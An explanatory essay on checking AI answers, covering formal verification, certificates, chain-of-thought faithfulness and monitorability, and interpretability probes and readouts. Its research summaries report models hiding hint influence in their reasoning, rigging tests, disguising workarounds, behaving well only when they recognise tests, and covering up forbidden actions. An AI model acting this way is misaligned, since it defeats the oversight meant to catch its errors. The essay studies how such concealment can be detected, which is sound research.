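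If the patient's kidneys are failing and clear only 10 per cent of the drug an hour, the same doses can push the concentration towards 20. The proof is still valid, but the world model is wrong. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* says more generally that proofs give assurance that an implementation meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposal to the models structural engineers use to estimate the forces on a bridge, and notes that the proposal's supporters hope for much stronger guarantees than engineers get.

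The best reply is to test the world model while the system runs, which Dalrymple and colleagues include in their approach. The pump's model predicts that, with no new dose, a concentration of 10 will fall to 8 in an hour. If a sensor then reads 9, the monitor can stop the pump. This works when something measurable goes wrong slowly enough for a safe response. It would be much harder for an AI that advises millions of people, because no comparable model predicts what they will do with the advice.

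Writing specifications is another difficulty, as the title of Galois' *Specifications Don't Exist* suggests. A drug has a toxic level, but nobody has formally defined acceptable harm to a company or a friendship. Even in mathematics, experts once took a month to translate the statement of one theorem into Lean, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). Miyazono (2025), in *Set Laws AI Must Prove It's Following*, expects AI to relieve the shortage of specialists. That would make specifications faster to write, but the people affected would still have to decide which risks they accept.

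Some critics look for limits in logic. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, published a proof that extends Kurt Gödel's reasoning to AI and presented it as a reason to continuously monitor and update AI systems. Results like Gödel's typically rule out a method that succeeds in every case. They still allow proofs about particular systems, especially simple ones like the pump's gate, and monitoring can be used alongside such proofs.

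Supporters of formal methods also argue that powerful AI systems will find and exploit any flaw in their surroundings, so a complex system without a safety proof is probably unsafe. This is a good reason to want proofs, but the world models and specifications that proofs require are still missing and hard to write.

### From gatekeepers to secure software

Safeguarded AI, the largest test of these ideas, has already narrowed its aims. The British research agency ARIA began the programme in 2024 to demonstrate AI with mathematical safety guarantees in critical industries, and so to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified "gatekeepers". According to Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised plan of May 2026, AI had improved faster than expected, so ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised models to building verification tools. Timely international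 agreement on gatekeepers had also become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It ends in late 2027.

The planned tools include a database that stores a theorem only if it comes with a valid proof, and checks new entries without rechecking everything else. Many AI agents could then build on each other's results without trusting each other. Ammann expects that people will then mostly have to trust the specifications and assumptions, so another part of the programme develops ways for people to audit those. As evidence that verified software can resist attack, she cites an American military project in which components such as the seL4 operating-system kernel withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter. The plan leaves control of power grids and medical devices for later, as the tools mature.

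Sarma, Steratore, Bhatt and Irving surveyed formal-methods experts in 2026 about a similarly limited goal. Their study examines whether formal methods could meaningfully secure the infrastructure on which AI runs, according to Society Speaks' *Verified Machine Learning Infrastructure* (2026). Such software has definite inputs and outputs, so securing it avoids the hardest problems with world models, but it doesn't make the AI model's answers correct.

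### Which tasks have short certificates?

Adi Shamir proved in 1992 that interactive proofs exist for every problem a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the question (*State of the Art Report*, 2023). However, the prover may need unlimited computing power, and practical schemes have to limit the work of both the prover and the verifier. *Essentially optimal interactive certificates in linear algebra* (2014) requires the verifier to do less work than any known algorithm for the task, and aims for a prover that does little more work than the best algorithm that produces no certificate.

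Some answers can be checked without a certificate. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* mentions Freivalds' test for whether two matrices A and B multiply to give C. The verifier picks a random list *r* of zeros and ones and compares A(B*r*) with C*r*. If C is wrong, the two results differ at least half the time, so 20 tests miss the error less than once in a million. For matrices with 1,000 rows and columns, each test takes about three million multiplications, compared with a billion for computing the product the usual way.

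Random checks work this well only if an error shows up in many of them. The same paper describes an organiser who checks a conference schedule by picking requirements at random. If the schedule violates just one of 500 requirements, each pick has a 1/500 chance of finding the violation, and the organiser needs about 2,300 picks to be 99 per cent sure of finding it. Checking all 500 once would be quicker and certain to find it. A good certificate has to spread the effects of an error so that a few checks will reveal it, and researchers know how to do this for calculations but not for ordinary prose.

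A certificate's length depends on its form. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, moving 20 discs takes at least 1,048,575 moves, so a complete list of them is very long, while a proof that the usual method works for any number of discs takes a few lines. Claims that something can't happen, such as the claim that 594 spheres won't fit, often lack an obvious certificate. Model checkers, which test whether a system can ever reach a forbidden state, face this problem, and *iSMC* (2026) has one justify its result through an interactive proof. For neural networks that control physical equipment, Ammann favours neural certificates. One kind gives each state of the system a number, like a height in a bowl. If every possible step lowers the number, the system must settle towards the bottom. Training can find a function that assigns these numbers, and a smaller program then checks that every possible step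 does lower them.

These methods don't help when nobody can formally define a correct answer. A learned verifier might, and *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) shows how one could be sound. The learner starts with a finite list of candidate verifiers that includes a correct one. It discards any that reject known correct arguments, and accepts a new argument only if all the remaining verifiers accept it. The correct verifier is never discarded, so no faulty argument passes. But the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the length of the list. With 1,000 candidates, the learner needs on the order of 100,000 examples to wrongly reject only about one per cent of correct arguments. In practice, nobody may know whether the list includes a correct verifier.

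A system can also leave some judgements to people. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes protocols that treat a task as a computation that occasionally requires a person's judgement, and that can expose a false claim using only a few of these judgements. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) develops protocols with a single prover, based on proofs that are efficient for both the prover and the verifier. These protocols need the task to be expressed as a computation, and they assume the person's judgements are correct.

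Researchers could design certificates for tasks that have none, one profession at a time. When a model updates a patient's list of medicines, for example, it could mark every drug mentioned in the record as continued, changed or stopped, and give a reason. A program could then reject any list that leaves a mention unexplained, which would automate part of the check for omissions. Pharmacists would judge only the reasons. The design would be progress if this took them much less time than compiling the list themselves, if most correct lists passed, and if a model trained to get dangerous lists accepted kept failing.

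## Whether written reasoning shows how the answer was reached

A certificate for a greatest common divisor is valid even if the model guessed the answer. Before answering almost any question, most leading models also write a chain of thought, a text in ordinary language that works through the problem and looks like a certificate. Developers use reinforcement learning to make this text useful, and call the results reasoning models. A reader can treat the text as an argument and check its steps, wherever they came from. It is riskier to treat the text as a record of how the model reached the answer, because that works only if the text is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

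### Sound arguments and faithful records

Suppose a user asks whether 2,491 is prime, and the prompt accidentally includes an answer key with the entry "not prime". The model takes its answer from the key, then looks for factors and writes that 47 × 53 = 2,491. This proves that 2,491 is not prime, and anyone can check it with one multiplication. But it is an unfaithful account of how the model reached its answer, because the model would have given the same answer without finding any factors.

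Another model is asked whether 91 is prime. It writes that 91 is odd, doesn't end in 5 and isn't divisible by 3, and concludes that it is prime. If the model really decided this way, its written reasoning is faithful, but the argument is bad because the model never tries 7, and 91 = 7 × 13. The reasoning is still useful because a reader can predict from it that the model will make the same mistake with 119, which is 7 × 17, but nobody could tell from the proof about 2,491 that the model will copy a wrong answer key.

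A faithful record of how a model reached its answer matters when checking the argument can't settle the question, or when the reader wants to know what the model will do next. Someone who only wants to know whether 2,491 is prime doesn't need one, because they can check the argument itself. A doctor, though, may want to know whether a plausible diagnosis came from a phrase in a nurse's note. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives another example. If a model does badly on a safety test, its actions may not show whether it lacked the ability or held back on purpose.

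### Planting a hint

Researchers test written reasoning by changing something and observing the effect, because they can't simply compare the text with the billions of calculations behind an answer. In a hint test, they ask the same question with and without a cue, such as a remark that a professor favours option B. If the cue changes the model's answer to B and the reasoning doesn't mention it, the reasoning has left out a cause of the answer.

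Turpin and colleagues ran an influential early test in 2023. In one set-up, they made (A) the correct option in every worked example. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) recounts that models followed such superficial cues and then wrote reasoning that rationalised the answer.

Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) repeated the test on reasoning models, using six kinds of hint. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. The texts that left out the hint were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so lack of space wasn't the reason. In a second experiment, the researchers rewarded a model for following hints to wrong answers. It learned to do so on more than 99 per cent of the prompts, but in five of six environments it mentioned the hint less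 than two per cent of the time. These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current models.

The rates also depend heavily on the hint, so no single percentage describes how faithful a model is. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study of 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than two per cent of helpful ones. Perhaps the model mentions harmful hints more often because they conflict with the rest of its work.

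Chance also complicates the test. Suppose a model picks B 40 per cent of the time without the hint and 70 per cent with it. Out of 100 answers with the hint, 70 are B, but about 40 of those would have been B anyway, so perfectly faithful reasoning would need to include the hint as a reason in only about 30 of the 70. Researchers therefore need to run each question several times or otherwise correct for chance. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a filter that makes such estimates less sensitive to questions where random variation is much larger than the effect of the hint.

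When a hint influences a model's answer but its written reasoning doesn't mention the hint, that is good evidence that the reasoning is incomplete. Mentioning the hint is weaker evidence of faithfulness, because the rest of the reasoning may still be invented and the test covers only planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions, without planted hints. One sign is that a model answers yes both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked the reverse, giving different reasoning each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and the pattern suggests that the model was inclined to say yes before it started reasoning. Reasoning models did this less than other models, but they were not entirely faithful.

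### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the reasoning. Lanham and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic truncated chains of thought, paraphrased them or inserted mistakes into them, then had the model answer from the altered text. In the example of 91, a researcher might insert the false statement that its digits add up to 12, which would make it divisible by 3. If the model now answers "not prime", its answer depends on the text. Lanham and colleagues found that models could often reach the right answer despite such changes.

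If a mistake is planted in a model's written reasoning and the answer doesn't change, the result is hard to interpret. The model may have computed the answer before writing anything, so that the text played no part in it, or it may have used the text and corrected the mistake without saying so. A changed answer shows that the model uses the text, but not that it follows the reasoning as written. It also shows this only for text the model didn't write, and the model may treat its own text differently.

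Parcalabescu and Frank (2024) object that all these tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with each other, not how the model works inside. They are right, and a direct test of its inner workings would have to involve the model's activations. Consistency is still worth measuring, because a reader may want to know whether the diagnosis would change without the nurse's note, and that question is about outputs.

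### From faithfulness to monitorability

Many researchers now study monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect or predict particular properties of a model's behaviour from what the reader is allowed to see. The reader, called a monitor, is usually another language model. Written reasoning can be incomplete and still give the monitor what it needs. For example, if a coding model writes that it will special-case the tests, a monitor can catch this even if the text omits how the model came up with the idea. *Lie to Me* points out that a model can also appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it leaves out a key factor.

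*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) calls monitoring a model's written reasoning a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. Researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere wrote the position paper. Current models reason in human language, so a monitor can look for an intention to misbehave before the model acts on it. Developers could lose this opportunity by changing the rewards in reinforcement learning, or by adopting architectures that reason in lists of numbers instead of words.

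OpenAI's *Monitoring Monitorability* describes three types of test. In intervention tests, researchers change something, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to detect whether the change influenced the answer. In process tests, the task can be solved in only a few ways, for example by using one of certain theorems, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In outcome tests, the monitor has to predict a measurable property of the output, such as whether the code cheats.

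A monitor's score is its true positive rate times its true negative rate. A monitor that catches 90 per cent of the cheating and clears 80 per cent of the honest work scores 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores zero because it clears no honest work, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. Monitors given the reasoning did substantially better than those given only actions and final outputs, and scores generally rose as the reasoning got longer.

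Having a language model grade the text itself takes fewer resources. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the text on legibility and on coverage, meaning whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer. These are good measures of an argument, but the factorisation of 2,491 would score well on both even though the model took its answer from the key.

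### What changed with GPT-6 Astra

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor reading only the reasoning did worse with Astra for most lengths of reasoning. Most of the gap came from Astra writing less, and more often nothing or almost nothing. In three of the test environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length.

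The gap remained in Patient Opinion, a set of health questions. The planted change shifted Astra's answers on average, but each chain of thought gave what looked like an independent reason for the answer. A doctor reading one of these texts would see no sign that anything else had influenced the answer. Astra's final answers in this environment mentioned the planted information more often than Sol's did, so a monitor that read only the answers did better with Astra than with Sol.

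In coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, Sol tended to write openly that it was bypassing a constraint, while Astra often described the same kind of workaround as ordinary code organisation. OpenAI doesn't regard Astra's wording as proof of deliberate concealment. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra separately and found its reasoning generally understandable, but more compressed than Sol's and with more unclear phrases.

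Some of the smaller differences are unreliable. When OpenAI's staff read the transcripts from one environment, they found that most of the monitor's apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader about what required the user's consent. The overall decline is better supported, because it appears across most environments and the shorter texts are an obvious cause.

### When a model has to write its reasoning down

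A language model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only so many steps in a row before it outputs a token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. This is why monitoring a model's written reasoning might work on difficult tasks. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* cites work by Emmons and colleagues (2025) showing that when a task is sufficiently difficult, the chain of thought is a necessary part of the computation. If a model needs the text to plan something complicated, it can't leave the plan out, at least while it reasons in readable language.

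The argument does not cover tasks below that level of difficulty, and the level is rising. The UK AI Security Institute measured the difficulty, expressed in minutes, of competition mathematics problems that a model can solve half the time without writing any reasoning. The figure was 3.6 minutes for Sol and 30.9 minutes for Astra. The institute warned that some of the problems may have been in Astra's training data, which would inflate its result. But OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more without written reasoning than earlier models, including on tasks that require an immediate number and so leave no room to work through the problem in the answer. Anthropic likewise found that Claude Mythos 5.2 solves more problems without written reasoning.

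OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that better prediction in the first stage of training let models do more without written reasoning. Developers measure this prediction by perplexity, where lower is better and a value of eight means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between eight equally likely tokens. Some changes in architecture also let models do more without written reasoning. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect proxies but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they scale.

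draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between perplexity and unwritten reasoning. The post also cites a press report that Astra is a looped transformer, a network that runs the same layers repeatedly and so fits more steps into each token. If perplexity is the main driver, the problem is hard to avoid, because lowering perplexity is the purpose of the first stage of training. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, has written that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing", where CoT stands for chain of thought.

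This trend harms written reasoning far more as a record of how the answer was reached than as an argument that the answer is right. A model that finds an answer without writing anything can still write a readable proof afterwards, but that proof, like the factorisation of 2,491, may show nothing about how the model found the answer.

### Restoring the record

*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways monitoring can fail. The reasoning may lack the information needed to predict the model's behaviour, it may contain that information in a form that is hard for anyone to understand, or the monitor may misjudge clear reasoning. A better monitor helps only with the last two, because it cannot recover missing information. The paper reports that training models explicitly for monitorability made them easier to monitor in several settings, whether or not they had previously become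 harder to monitor, and it links the gains to more faithful reasoning. It is not yet known whether the gains survive further training or last when models need written reasoning less.

Developers who want to base a safety case on written reasoning also have to know what a model can do without it. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for testing which dangerous abilities a model has when it can't write anything down. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' perplexity relates to the difficulty of the problems they can solve without written reasoning. Such figures would at least show where monitoring written reasoning stops offering protection.

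A hospital trial could test whether training for monitorability had made a model's written reasoning a better record of how it reached its answers. Researchers would add a misleading remark to some patients' files and have the model diagnose each case several times with the remark and several times without it, to find which diagnoses depended on it. Doctors would read the reasoning and predict which diagnoses would change if the remark were removed. A control group would make the same predictions from the diagnosis and a separately written argument for it. The training would have worked if the first group predicted much better, including for kinds of remark not used in the training, and if the model's diagnoses were no less accurate. The advantage should also persist in the next, more capable model, which is a harder requirement because that model could make the same diagnoses without writing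 anything.

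## Reading a model's internals to check an answer

A reason that a model leaves out of its written reasoning can still show up in its activations, the internal numbers from which it computes every answer. Most interpretability research studies these numbers to understand models in general, but a doctor reading a hospital summary may only need to know whether to believe one drug name. A probe could give her a warning score for that name, circuit tracing could give her a diagram of the steps that led to it, and a readout could describe in a few words what the model represented internally as it wrote. All of these methods need access to the activations, so users of a closed model depend on its developer to run them.

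### Probes for invented facts

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. At each token, the activations at one layer form a list of several thousand numbers, *h*. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability:

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

Here *w* is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number to a value between zero and one. Training changes only *w* and *b*, not the model. Calculating the score adds almost no computation to generating text, and the score is ready as soon as the token is.

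Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, used probes to detect invented people, dates, citations and similar details. They had open models write long factual answers, then had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web and mark each detail as supported or not. A phrase marked as unsupported often includes harmless tokens. In "born in 2002", only the "02" may be wrong. Late in training, the probe therefore had to give a high score to just one token in an invented detail, but low scores to every token in a genuine one. Another version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's own layers. This improves detection but can alter what the model writes, unless training penalises such changes.

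The table shows the results for Llama-3.3-70B. The three middle columns give the chance that a randomly chosen invented detail scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy, an older method, generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe | Errors the LoRA probe catches with 10% false alarms |
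|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The training data included neither the medical nor the mathematics set. The mathematics result is more surprising because the probe had to judge whole solutions, which usually contain no names that a model could make up. But with the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, semantic entropy did as well as the linear probe on mathematics.

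Suppose a summary contains 100 names and dates, ten of them invented. A probe that catches 70 per cent of errors with 10 per cent false alarms flags seven invented details and nine genuine ones. Checking only those 16 finds most of the errors with about a sixth of the work. But three of the 84 unflagged details are still wrong, and nothing distinguishes them from the rest. These rates are also approximate, because the labels used to measure them contain mistakes. When Obeso and colleagues planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages, their labelling system caught 81 per cent of them and wrongly marked 16 per cent of the unchanged details as errors.

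Probes trained on one model detected invented details in other models' text nearly as well as in that model's own. This suggests that the probes mostly detect how plausible a statement is given what a model has learned, rather than an internal signal of whether the model that wrote it was uncertain. They did worse on text from larger models, possibly because that text includes true facts that a smaller model never learned. Probes on a small model may therefore be poor at detecting invented details in a much stronger model's answers.

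Software can stop an answer partway when a probe gives it a high score. On a set of short factual questions, Llama-3.3-70B attempted about 80 per cent and got fewer than 30 per cent of those right. Stopping at high scores raised that share, but blocking a meaningful number of wrong answers also blocked about half of the correct ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for practical use. Their probes target invented details, so they may miss errors that combine real things wrongly, such as a real drug listed for the wrong patient.

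*Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, applies probes to a model's behavior instead of facts. Reward hacking means earning the reward without doing the task as intended, for example by rigging a program's tests. Goodfire reports that a clear internal signal accompanies reward hacking and that probes detect it in real time. Such a warning could help someone judge a program that passes all its tests.

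A probe shows that the activations contain some information, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Obeso and colleagues cite work that found directions in the activations that indicate whether a model has information about a given person or place, and showed that these directions influence whether it answers or declines. Someone who only wants a warning that an answer may be wrong doesn't need this test, but does need the probe's error rates measured on similar answers.

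### Circuit tracing

A probe gives a score without an explanation. Circuit tracing tries to explain a particular answer by working out which internal steps produced it. Single neurons, the network's basic units, have seemed poorly suited to this because many respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

Researchers therefore train a second network to describe the first in cleaner units, which they call features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary:

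*h* ≈ *a*₁*d*₁ + *a*₂*d*₂ + …

Each *d* is a feature, each *a* is its strength, and almost all the strengths are zero. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* (2024) explored a variant called a transcoder, which takes the input to part of a layer and predicts that part's output using only a few active features. Replacing the original parts with transcoders gives a replacement model that does roughly the same calculation in units people can name.

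Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used a replacement model to study Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). For a single prompt, they added a correction wherever the replacement differed from the original, so that both gave exactly the same output. They then calculated how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and dropped the weak connections. The result was an attribution graph, a diagram of the main routes from the prompt to the answer. People named the features by looking at the texts that activate them.

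The last step is to test the graph on the original model. When Claude had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph led from "Dallas" through features for Texas to "Austin". If the graph is right, replacing the Texas features with those for California should change the answer to "Sacramento", and it did.

Another example is the sum 36 + 59. The graph showed two parallel routes. One estimated the rough size of the result, and the other worked out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95, the correct answer. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. That method also works, but the graph showed a different one, so Claude's account was unfaithful. A graph might expose an unfaithful account of a diagnosis in the same way.

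Few users could get such a graph for their own question. Lindsey and colleagues found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the graph for a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours to interpret. The corrections represent computation nobody has explained. The method also takes as given which earlier words the model draws on at each step, so a graph might show that a nurse's note contributed to a diagnosis, but not why the model drew on the note instead of the test results.

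Interventions can mislead too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers disable one. An unchanged answer therefore doesn't prove that the disabled part played no role.

Nanda and Engels' team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 working on sparse autoencoders, which performed poorly on practical tasks. The team had predicted that a classifier built on a few interpretable features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but it mostly didn't. Using features to remove particular knowledge from a model also worked badly. The team had been measuring progress by how closely the autoencoder reproduced the model's activations, but they didn't know how small the error had to be for the autoencoder to be useful in practice. They still consider sparse autoencoders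 useful for finding things nobody thought to look for, such as a model's hidden goal. This helps a researcher exploring a model more than someone with a specific question about one answer.

### Readouts into words

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns an activation into a ranked list of words. It measures how a small change to the activations at one layer would alter those at the final layer, both for the current token and for later ones. Averaging this effect over many positions in 1,000 texts gives a table of numbers, *J*, for each layer. The readout is then

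lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*Jh*)),

where *W* is the model's own table for turning final activations into token scores, norm rescales the numbers, and softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The average is meant to capture words that the model is generally disposed to say when it has this activation, now or later, rather than words that only one particular text calls for. An older method, the logit lens, leaves out *J* and treats an intermediate activation as if it were already a final one.

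When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the readout included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the output. In other examples, the readout showed that the model had registered a bug in some code, or a prompt injection (text planted to hijack a model) in search results. A reader of a research report would want to know if the model had registered one of its sources as a prompt injection but cited it anyway. According to *Anthropic's J-Lens*, an engineer's analysis, monitoring for a small set of words as the model writes takes almost no extra computation.

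Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether changing these representations changes behaviour. In safety tests, the readout sometimes contained "fake" or "fictional", and removing those representations could cause harmful behaviour that the model had not otherwise shown. But Hugging Face's *J-Space* reports that after the researchers altered the representation of Spanish, Claude answered a question about a Spanish passage with "Victor Hugo", a French author, yet still continued the passage in good Spanish. The model apparently used the passage's language in two ways, and the intervention affected only one of them.

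The lens therefore covers only part of the computation. A model can still write fluently and draw many automatic inferences when all the representations the lens reads are suppressed, although it struggles with more complex reasoning. An error in this automatic processing may never appear in the list. The basic lens also covers only concepts that fit in a single token, and its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly noise.

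A failed replication, *J-Lens*, compared the Jacobian lens with the logit lens on two versions of GPT-2. The Jacobian lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small version and at 22 of 23 layers of the medium one. Both models are old and much smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the result may not carry over, but users shouldn't assume the lens works on a model where nobody has tested it.

In *Circuits Updates* (October 2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey presented a refinement called the J++ lens. They found that very noisy measurements at some text positions distort the average. Their version sorts activations into clusters, computes a separate *J* for each and combines them with learned weights, which in practice mostly discard the bad clusters. It revealed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they ask readers to treat the work as preliminary.

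A list of words doesn't show how the words are related. "Penicillin" and "allergy" could mean that the patient has the allergy or that she doesn't. Natural language autoencoders write sentences instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains two copies of the model under study, one to describe an activation in words and the other to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt activation is to the original, the higher the score.

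Rebuilding an activation from its description is a real check, because accurate rebuilding would be impossible if the description carried no information. But it doesn't test each sentence. Training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so a false detail isn't penalized if the rebuilt activation is just as close to the original. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives an example of a description that quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a text that didn't contain it. Anyone can catch that mistake by reading the text, but an invented claim about the model's internal reasoning is much harder to catch. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for themes that recur across descriptions and try to confirm them by other methods. This works better for investigating a whole model than for checking one answer, which may offer few descriptions to compare.

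The descriptions have nonetheless revealed things that written reasoning did not. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, 16 per cent of the descriptions suggested that it was aware of being tested, though it never wrote that it was. On a standard coding benchmark, descriptions suggested this awareness on 26 per cent of problems. *AI Safety at the Frontier* puts the noise floor, measured on ordinary use, at four per cent. It also reports that the descriptions changed as predicted when researchers steered the model's awareness or made the scenarios more realistic.

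Anthropic also tried the method in an auditing game, in which an investigator has to find the hidden motive behind dozens of odd habits in a deliberately corrupted model. Without access to the model's training data, investigators succeeded 12 to 15 per cent of the time with the descriptions and less than three per cent without them, even when they had other interpretability tools. The descriptions helped a lot, but most attempts still failed. The method also takes a lot of computation, because it generates hundreds of tokens for every activation it describes.

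### Full understanding or practical results

Because these tools are weak, researchers disagree about what interpretability should aim for. The field's original goal was to reverse-engineer networks completely, as a programmer might turn a compiled program back into readable source code. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field's founders hoped to explain existing safety problems and anticipate those of future models. A complete account of a network would also be the surest way to rule out a hidden cause behind an answer.

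Some researchers think that reading a model's internals to check an answer is closer than it looked. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread the evidence for tangled neurons. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image model, were easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same model size and training data, 99 to 100 per cent were. Cammarata says that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of adjustable numbers, but calls the essay a working hypothesis. testingthewaters finds the work convincing but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to their unpublished architectures. Even if every neuron has a clear role, someone checking an answer still has to explain how a great many of them combined to produce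 it.

In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that over the past year it had stopped treating the complete reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. Nanda, Engels and colleagues were disappointed by progress toward it, including their own, and thought most existing methods struggled with large models that use tools and reason at length. They now choose a practical problem, find a measurable task that stands in for it, and try the simplest methods first.

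Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. The company's researchers compared the model's activations on two contrasting prompts and used the difference to find a direction for this awareness. When they subtracted that direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about eight per cent. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite years of work on them.

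One reader of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that nobody could have planned the most important discoveries this way, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of their theories before inventing them. A critic in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that once a method has to beat simpler alternatives on a task, researchers keep what scores well rather than what adds to understanding. The critic also says that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, because nobody can trace a description back to the part of the activation that led to it, and the description may be invented. Both objections have some force, but the 2024 work on sparse autoencoders shows that researchers can pursue understanding for a long time without a way to tell whether they are getting closer.

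Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar shift in December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), it now favours work likely to improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Claude and other systems had attacked real computers and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to find out why. Written reasoning was also becoming less informative as models did more without it. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, but translating activations into text was proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. However, the team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

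For now, the practical approach is probably more useful to someone deciding whether to trust one answer. She can use a warning with a known error rate even if nobody understands the signal behind it, but an elegant explanation of a mechanism helps her little if nobody knows how often such explanations are wrong. The practical approach is less useful when the tool finds nothing.

### What an explanation leaves out

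Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has a hidden motive, and an auditor would find it 15 per cent of the time, the best rate in Anthropic's game. If the auditor finds nothing, the chance that the motive exists falls only to about 46 per cent. This calculation needs a known detection rate, which the game provides. For most explanations of single answers, nobody knows how often they leave out something important.

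Some explanations of a model's internals may not describe anything real. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis made many comparisons without correcting for chance, and found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks, whose weights are still random. More than one explanation may also fit the same measurements. Méloux and colleagues propose treating an explanation as a statistical estimate with a stated uncertainty, and testing it against explicit alternatives.

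Researchers usually test an explanation of a model's answer by changing the part it names, which shows whether that part matters. To find out whether other parts matter too, they can keep the named parts fixed and replace the rest with activations from other prompts. If the explanation is complete, the answer should stay the same. The test has to limit how many parts an explanation can name, because one that named every part of the network would pass automatically. A failure is also hard to interpret, since the replacement activations may disrupt the network in ways unrelated to the original answer.

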